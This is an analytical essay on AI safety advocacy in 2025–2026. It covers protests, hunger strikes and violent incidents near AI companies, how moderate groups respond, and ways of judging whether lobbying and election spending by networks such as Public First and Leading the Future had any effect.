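Another hunger strike began outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Elliot Callender, 22, wants the company to stop using AI to improve AI and to spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender reasons that a strike of more than 40 days would be bad press for Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). Hunger strikes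 endanger only the participants, so experiments about stone-throwing are a poor guide to how the public will react to a hunger strike.

The events of November 2025 were much more serious. Stop AI said Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. Members feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company staff. On 21 November callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told employees to stay inside. Nobody was hurt. Kirchner disappeared, and Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says he was still missing in July 2026. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

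In April 2026 police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. His lawyer and parents say he was in a severe mental health crisis. Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages over two years on PauseAI's forum, which anyone can join. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

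Critics blamed the movement's message as well as the attacker. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety groups, told Fortune that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has consequences. The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn* reports that an OpenAI employee objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". Simpson and colleagues thought this kind of association could turn a radical flank into a liability.

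That August, Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. Kaufmyn is believed to be the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. In September, vandals smashed windows at Mila, a Canadian research institute, and at a software company nearby. Mila was itself campaigning for safer AI as a member of the Pro-Human AI Coalition's steering committee.

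No published experiment seems to have tested how the public reacts to radical tactics in AI safety advocacy. Harrison noted in *Go Mobilize* that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests work, and the later trials compared arguments about AI, not tactics. The climate results may not carry over to AI, because Friends of the Earth was already well known when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, while many people who see a blockade at OpenAI could not name a moderate AI group.

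### Are AI safety groups separate enough?

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as clearly distinct and opponents can't link them. He thinks AI safety groups won't meet these conditions because they share funders, and because so few people know the field that its most visible protests will define it for the public. He also says senior officials in the Trump administration watch where AI safety money comes from and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the main donors.

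Connections to more radical groups are easy to find. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder and organised the declaration that unions and churches signed. PauseAI's British branch organised the London march of February 2026 with Pull the Plug. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, Jacob Coxon and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo joined a protest outside its headquarters. Later that day, Stop AI members blocked the entrance and police arrested about four people, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. A reader could easily assume that Coxon, Kokotajlo and the people who blocked the entrance belonged to one group.

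An opponent can connect a teachers' union to a threat of murder in a few steps: the union signed a text from the Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, where Stop AI's founders were once active. Each step is true, but the chain is badly misleading. PauseAI removed those founders because of their tactics. The groups share people and events more than money, and the press coverage gives no sign that the institute has paid for Stop AI's work.

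Leicht is probably right that the link is hard to break in the short term. Elmore was travelling to a lawful demonstration at the Capitol when Altman's home was attacked, and she had to answer questions about a man she had no reason to think was closely connected to her group. But the association was not ruinous. Three months later Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and that autumn PauseAI gained volunteers faster than before. The hack of Hugging Face may have hidden some of the damage by giving people a stronger reason to worry about AI.

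The experiments don't settle the argument either. The moderate groups in them gained without denouncing anyone, so a public break may not be necessary. But nobody told participants that the two groups shared a donor or former members. An experiment that added this information would test Leicht's objection directly.

### What a moderate group can do

A moderate group's best response to violence is to distance itself publicly. Doing so may strengthen the contrast that helps moderates, and it gives journalists an answer before opponents supply one. PauseAI was able to say how many messages Moreno-Gama had posted and that he held no role in the group, which was more useful than a general statement of regret. It is less clear whether a group should distance itself from lawbreaking that harms nobody. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and expects AI companies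 to use it to portray campaigners as criminals. But a group that denounces every blockade keeps the blockades in the news and may offend volunteers who admire the people arrested. It can criticise the tactic and still support the grievance behind it. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a university blog on climate research, suggests that radical and moderate groups both benefit when they stress the same concerns.

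It makes sense for a lobbying group to stay silent about a protest that is small or lawful and that few people have noticed. The group also has little to gain from commenting on a hunger strike, because praise might encourage someone to continue at the risk of their life, and criticism would look heartless. Silence is a mistake after a threat or an attack, because reporters will look for connections to the group whether or not it comments.

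Quiet contact lets groups avoid getting in each other's way. A speaker who knows that others plan to block a door in the afternoon can decide whether to attend in the morning. People close to a radical group are also the most likely to notice that someone is becoming dangerous, and Kirchner's friends were the ones who warned the police. But leaked messages would look like coordination, and a group that learns of a planned crime may face legal problems itself. It is safer to limit contact to dates and safety concerns, and to exclude money and joint planning.

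Groups can agree on a rule against violence more easily than on civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids and Stop AI practises. Both already reject violence, so they could sign a short text that bans violence, threats and the publication of home addresses. The text could not reasonably ban warnings of human extinction, since that danger is the reason these groups exist and Anthropic has described existential risks to its own investors. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after an attack because it gives people something else to do. That is a reason for moderates to accept peaceful radicals instead of trying to exclude them.

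Such a rule would not stop a determined individual. Moreno-Gama asked about Stop AI's rule, got a clear answer and left the forum. The rule therefore needs to specify who removes a person who breaks it or starts testing its limits, who tells the other groups, and who calls the police if there is a threat.

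## Judging whether a campaign worked

As with the FRONTIER Act, several groups can often say that a bill has moved towards what they wanted, but few can show that their work changed it.

Animal Ask, which studies campaign opportunities for animal advocates, splits policy success into two parts. The baseline is the chance that a proposal succeeds with no extra effort. The counterfactual impact is what lobbying adds to that chance. Suppose a bill has a 30 per cent chance of passing without a campaign and 40 per cent with one. If it passes after a campaign, there is a one in four chance (10 ÷ 40) that the campaign made the difference, assuming the campaign could only help. On average, a group with ten such wins would have caused two or three of them, and nobody could tell which. 50CAN's win rates for its education campaigns don't include a baseline.

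### Four measures of influence

Researchers can compare the outcome with what each advocate wanted, as Junk and Romeijn did. Other people can check the result, but everyone on the winning side gets the same credit. By this measure, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium on state AI laws, a group that had signed one letter did as well as one that had lobbied for weeks. The measure also overstates the influence of groups that defend existing policy, as Romeijn recognised. The result depends on the scale too. California's SB 53 is a win if the only options are win and loss, but it would score lower on a finer scale because it doesn't require audits.

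Evaluators can also ask lobbyists and officials who has influence. Their answers can cover work that leaves no public trace, such as persuading a legislator to drop a clause before publishing a bill. But lobbyists overrate their own success, according to research that Animal Ask reviewed. A group can also get a reputation for influence from having a lot of money. That reputation may then give it real influence, because a politician who fears the group may give way before it has spent anything.

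Comparing similar cases comes closest to measuring the baseline. If an evaluator finds two bills alike in everything but the campaign, the difference in their progress is a fair estimate of what the campaign added. But groups tend to lobby when they expect to win, so the bills with campaigns were often more likely to pass anyway. Choosing at random which legislators to approach would solve this, but such experiments are rare. Animal Ask found only one study that isolated the counterfactual impact of lobbying, and it covered one issue in one place. Comparisons can also be made too early. Someone evaluating SB 1047 in 2024 would have recorded a defeat and missed the expert group whose work helped lead to SB 53.

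Interviews with decision makers can reveal what they had planned to do before anyone lobbied them. Marsha Blackburn knows better than anyone whether she would have abandoned her compromise on the moratorium without pressure from campaigners. But politicians would usually rather credit voters or conscience than a lobby group, and they may flatter a group that could be useful later. Interviews also miss influence that the politician never noticed. If an official drops an idea because AI companies would obviously object, the companies have got their way without lobbying.

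Some political scientists doubt that anyone can estimate success rates for lobbying, because so much depends on timing, opponents and the political mood. Frank Baumgartner, who led the study of 98 Washington issues, compares lobbying to the weather, in that researchers can understand the climate but can't forecast a particular day. A campaign can still use several measures together, since they tend to go wrong in different ways. If a bill's text changed after a meeting, and both the legislator's staff and an opponent credit the meeting, the evidence that the meeting influenced the bill is much stronger than any one of these facts alone.

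### The 2026 election scorecards

Counting winners can be a misleading way to judge an election campaign, even though elections look easier to judge than bills because every race has a winner. The 2026 results for Public First, which supports AI regulation, and its rival Leading the Future show this. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its gift on elections, although Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

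The November figures below come from a Bloomberg article on NDTV Profit, and the summer figures from a CNBC article on Rep. Lieu's official website.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Primaries won by its candidates, summer 2026 | 10 of 11 | 25 of 26, with two still to come |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 (59 per cent) | 41 of 48 (85 per cent), with two races uncalled |

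Leading the Future had the higher win rate in November, but it chose easier races. NDTV Profit notes that many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. In the Texas primaries in March, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, who both had Donald Trump's endorsement and won outright. Public First's three Texas candidates all went to run-offs. In North Carolina, it spent $1.62 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. Transformer concluded that Public First was choosing candidates it liked and helping them win, while Leading the Future was claiming credit for candidates who were already certain to win.

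The record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, shows how much backing favourites can raise a win rate. Fairshake claimed winners in 86 of its 93 races in 2026, or 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

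Some invented probabilities illustrate how much the choice of races could affect the AI networks' win totals. Suppose that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning before it spent anything, and the other eight each had an even chance. It should then have expected 42 wins without its spending, one more than it got. If Public First's 17 candidates each had an even chance, it should have expected between eight and nine wins, and it got ten. Luck alone would typically move either total by about two, so neither record would show whether the money had helped.

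A fair comparison needs ratings from before the network started spending, and these are harder to find. Citation Needed's *Elections*, the tracker that White runs, uses the Cook Political Report's ratings from late October, which may already reflect months of advertising.

The national swing to the Democrats also affected both records. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In that state, Senator Darline Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her behalf according to Stan, or more than $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). AI money may have hurt her, but Democrats also won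 in Texas that night, so the national mood may have mattered more.

Public First gained from the swing in some places and lost from it in others. Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing. Public First also spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in an Alabama primary, and he lost in November even though the state had redrawn the district to favour his party. White (2026) reports both figures in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. A network that had supported only Democrats would have had a better year, even if its advertisements had changed no votes.

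The Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, had an even better record in the contests it chose. It spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in her primary, and Buckhout lost. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, it also spent over $1 million against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. They lost too. The swing is an obvious explanation for the two Republican defeats, but not for Gomez's. His race is therefore the most useful of the three for judging whether the group's money worked, though a local dispute or a strong challenger could also explain the result.

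Spending in a safe seat can still be worthwhile, because the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress in a district that one party always wins. Leading the Future told reporters that it concentrated on primaries because its spending did more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. By late October the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. An evaluator should therefore judge each payment by the contest it was meant to affect, so a $500,000 advertisement in a close primary should get no extra credit if the candidate wins easily in November.

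Even the total spending is uncertain. The two networks' figures add up to at least $117 million, but Stan cites $79 million from White's tracker for all AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker omits state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million, but this omission explains only a small part of the gap.

That Florida race also shows that electing a candidate doesn't guarantee a policy win. Byron Donalds won, then came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". Leading the Future may not need many loyal allies, though, if it only wants to block a bill. For both networks, the winners' votes after January 2027 will be better evidence of success than the number of races won.

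### What Alex Bores's defeat showed

The most expensive fight between the networks was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores was far from the lead at that point and thought the attack had boosted his campaign.

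By March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on attack ads, and each network had a poll suggesting that its own money was working. In Public First's poll, Bores led with 20 per cent, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Leading the Future's poll had Bores third with 11 per cent and Lasher at 6 per cent. Another candidate's poll also had Bores at 11 per cent. Prediction markets had Lasher well ahead.

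Lasher won, leading Bores by 39 per cent to 35 with 85 per cent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Sources agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, but disagree on how much was spent to support him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* says Public First spent roughly $13 million, and NDTV Profit says $15 million. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts spending by all the groups on his side at more than $18 million, including about $12 million from Public First. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the combined figure at $19 million. Some of the difference comes from whether a source counts one network or several. A super PAC funded by former mayor Michael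 Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher.

Both networks had some reason to be pleased with the result. Brad Carson of Public First called it "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money AI safety supporters could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought Public First was making excuses, saying "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack and that the backlash had almost got him into Congress. Leading the Future said little in public, but someone familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to target another candidate in the same way.

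Nobody can say how much of Bores's rise came from the backlash. His supporters also paid for a huge advertising campaign, and Governor Hochul had signed his bill in December, either of which could have made him better known. Lasher had the endorsements of Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, so he might have won even if neither network had spent anything. Bores's loss is therefore weak evidence that the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him worked.

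The result also did little for the industry's policy aims. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, which Bores had not backed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. But AI safety groups lost the chance to have an expert on their issue in Congress, which matters if few other members are willing to draft a bill.

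Leading the Future also wanted to warn other politicians away from regulation. The warning did not stop everyone, since Trahan and Obernolte introduced their bill a month later, but it may have added to the caution that Leicht describes among party leaders. Counting the legislators who sponsored AI bills before and after the primary would be a better test of whether the warning worked than Bores's share of the vote.

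Carson's claim of a strategic victory has some support. Greg Brockman of OpenAI cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many of the company's employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. Public First may therefore have spent less on the race than it cost Leading the Future. Carson says pressure from his network led OpenAI to distance itself further from Leading the Future, but the employees might have objected to the attack on Bores even if Public First had stayed out.

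### Counting supportive politicians

Campaigns that have not reached a vote need earlier signs of progress, such as ControlAI's count of more than 100 supportive British parliamentarians. The number of supporters is better evidence than the number of meetings, because supporters have put their names to something their colleagues and voters can read.

The number of members who signed is a reasonable guide to what individual members might do. They can ask questions, speak in debates and propose amendments, and a minister who wants an AI bill can see where to look for votes. The number is a much poorer guide to whether a law will pass, because the House of Commons has 650 members, ministers control most of its timetable, and party managers tell members how to vote. A backbencher who signed a statement when doing so carried no political risk might not defy the party when the government opposes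 a specific clause.

Some of the 100 may also have agreed with ControlAI before the campaign. PauseAI got 60 parliamentarians to sign its letter about Google's broken promise, and if many of the same names appear on both lists, the two campaigns are counting the same sympathetic people. ControlAI could check for prior agreement by looking up what each supporter had said about AI before the first briefing.

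The group could learn more from an experiment. Suppose it has 200 members still to approach and can brief only 100 of them in the next six months. If it chose those 100 at random, it could compare how many in each half went on to mention AI risk in Parliament. If 15 more members did so in the briefed half, that would be a good estimate of the briefings' effect. The experiment would require almost nothing extra from the group, because half of the members had to wait anyway. Members talk to each other, so the comparison might understate the effect.

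### How funders judged the Center for AI Policy

Unlike ControlAI, the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025 for lack of money, had no single number to show donors. It asked Congress to require licences and independent audits for advanced AI, but Congress passed no such law. Over two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings, which reached more than 150 of them. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three offices accepted its changes to draft legislation, including one that gave a safety office wider powers.

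Some funders thought that a weak advocacy group could use up politicians' limited time for the subject, or do lasting damage by making AI safety partisan. They also had doubts about this organisation, which had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two of its founding staff left early after disagreements over direction.

A former staff member accepted much of the criticism of the organisation but thought funders had held advocacy to too high a standard. Grant-makers prefer quick, concrete results, while relationships in Congress may take years to produce anything. Major funders also employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists, which could make research proposals easier for them to value. In response to the worry about politicians' time, the former staff member argued that interest can grow. Representative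 Bill Foster spoke at one of the Center's events and later attended others on AI safety, but he may have been interested already, so his case doesn't establish that the event increased his interest.

The same person conceded that nobody really knew what difference the Center had made. The three changes to draft bills are the best evidence, because someone could compare the texts and ask the offices whether they would have made the changes anyway. The meetings show only that the staff worked hard. One congressman's letter to AI companies echoed the wording of the Center's survey of candidates, which suggests influence but could be a coincidence.

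Funders could reasonably expect the Center to have a clear strategy and the right staff, but not to prove that it had changed the law. Academics with far more data have struggled to show that lobbying in general changes laws. The Center's closure is therefore better evidence of how funders viewed one organisation than of whether advocacy works. Donors who reject a group because its effects are uncertain should also ask whether the research they fund instead has changed any decisions.

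### Keeping a record from the start

Most of the evidence missing from these cases is almost impossible to reconstruct after a campaign, but a group can easily collect it beforehand in four steps.

1. Write down the winning result, as 50CAN's teams did, but add a date and say what would count as partial success. "The committee passes the bill by 30 June with outside audits intact" is clear enough for an opponent to check.

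2. List the decision makers by name, with each one's position at the start. If three of a committee's nine members already support the bill, the campaign cannot later claim those three votes.

3. Record what the decision makers would probably do anyway. Animal Ask suggests using expert judgement or panels of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They should estimate the chance of success without the campaign, and they should have no stake in it.

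4. After the decision, have an outsider interview the people who made it, including those who voted the other way. The interviewer should ask what else influenced them before mentioning the campaign.

A single campaign, even a well-documented one, will rarely show whether a group influenced the outcome, but several together can. Suppose forecasters gave each of ten unrelated campaigns a 30 per cent chance of succeeding without the group's help. Three wins would be no sign of influence, since that is the number expected without the group. If the forecasts were sound, six or more wins would happen by luck only about one time in twenty.
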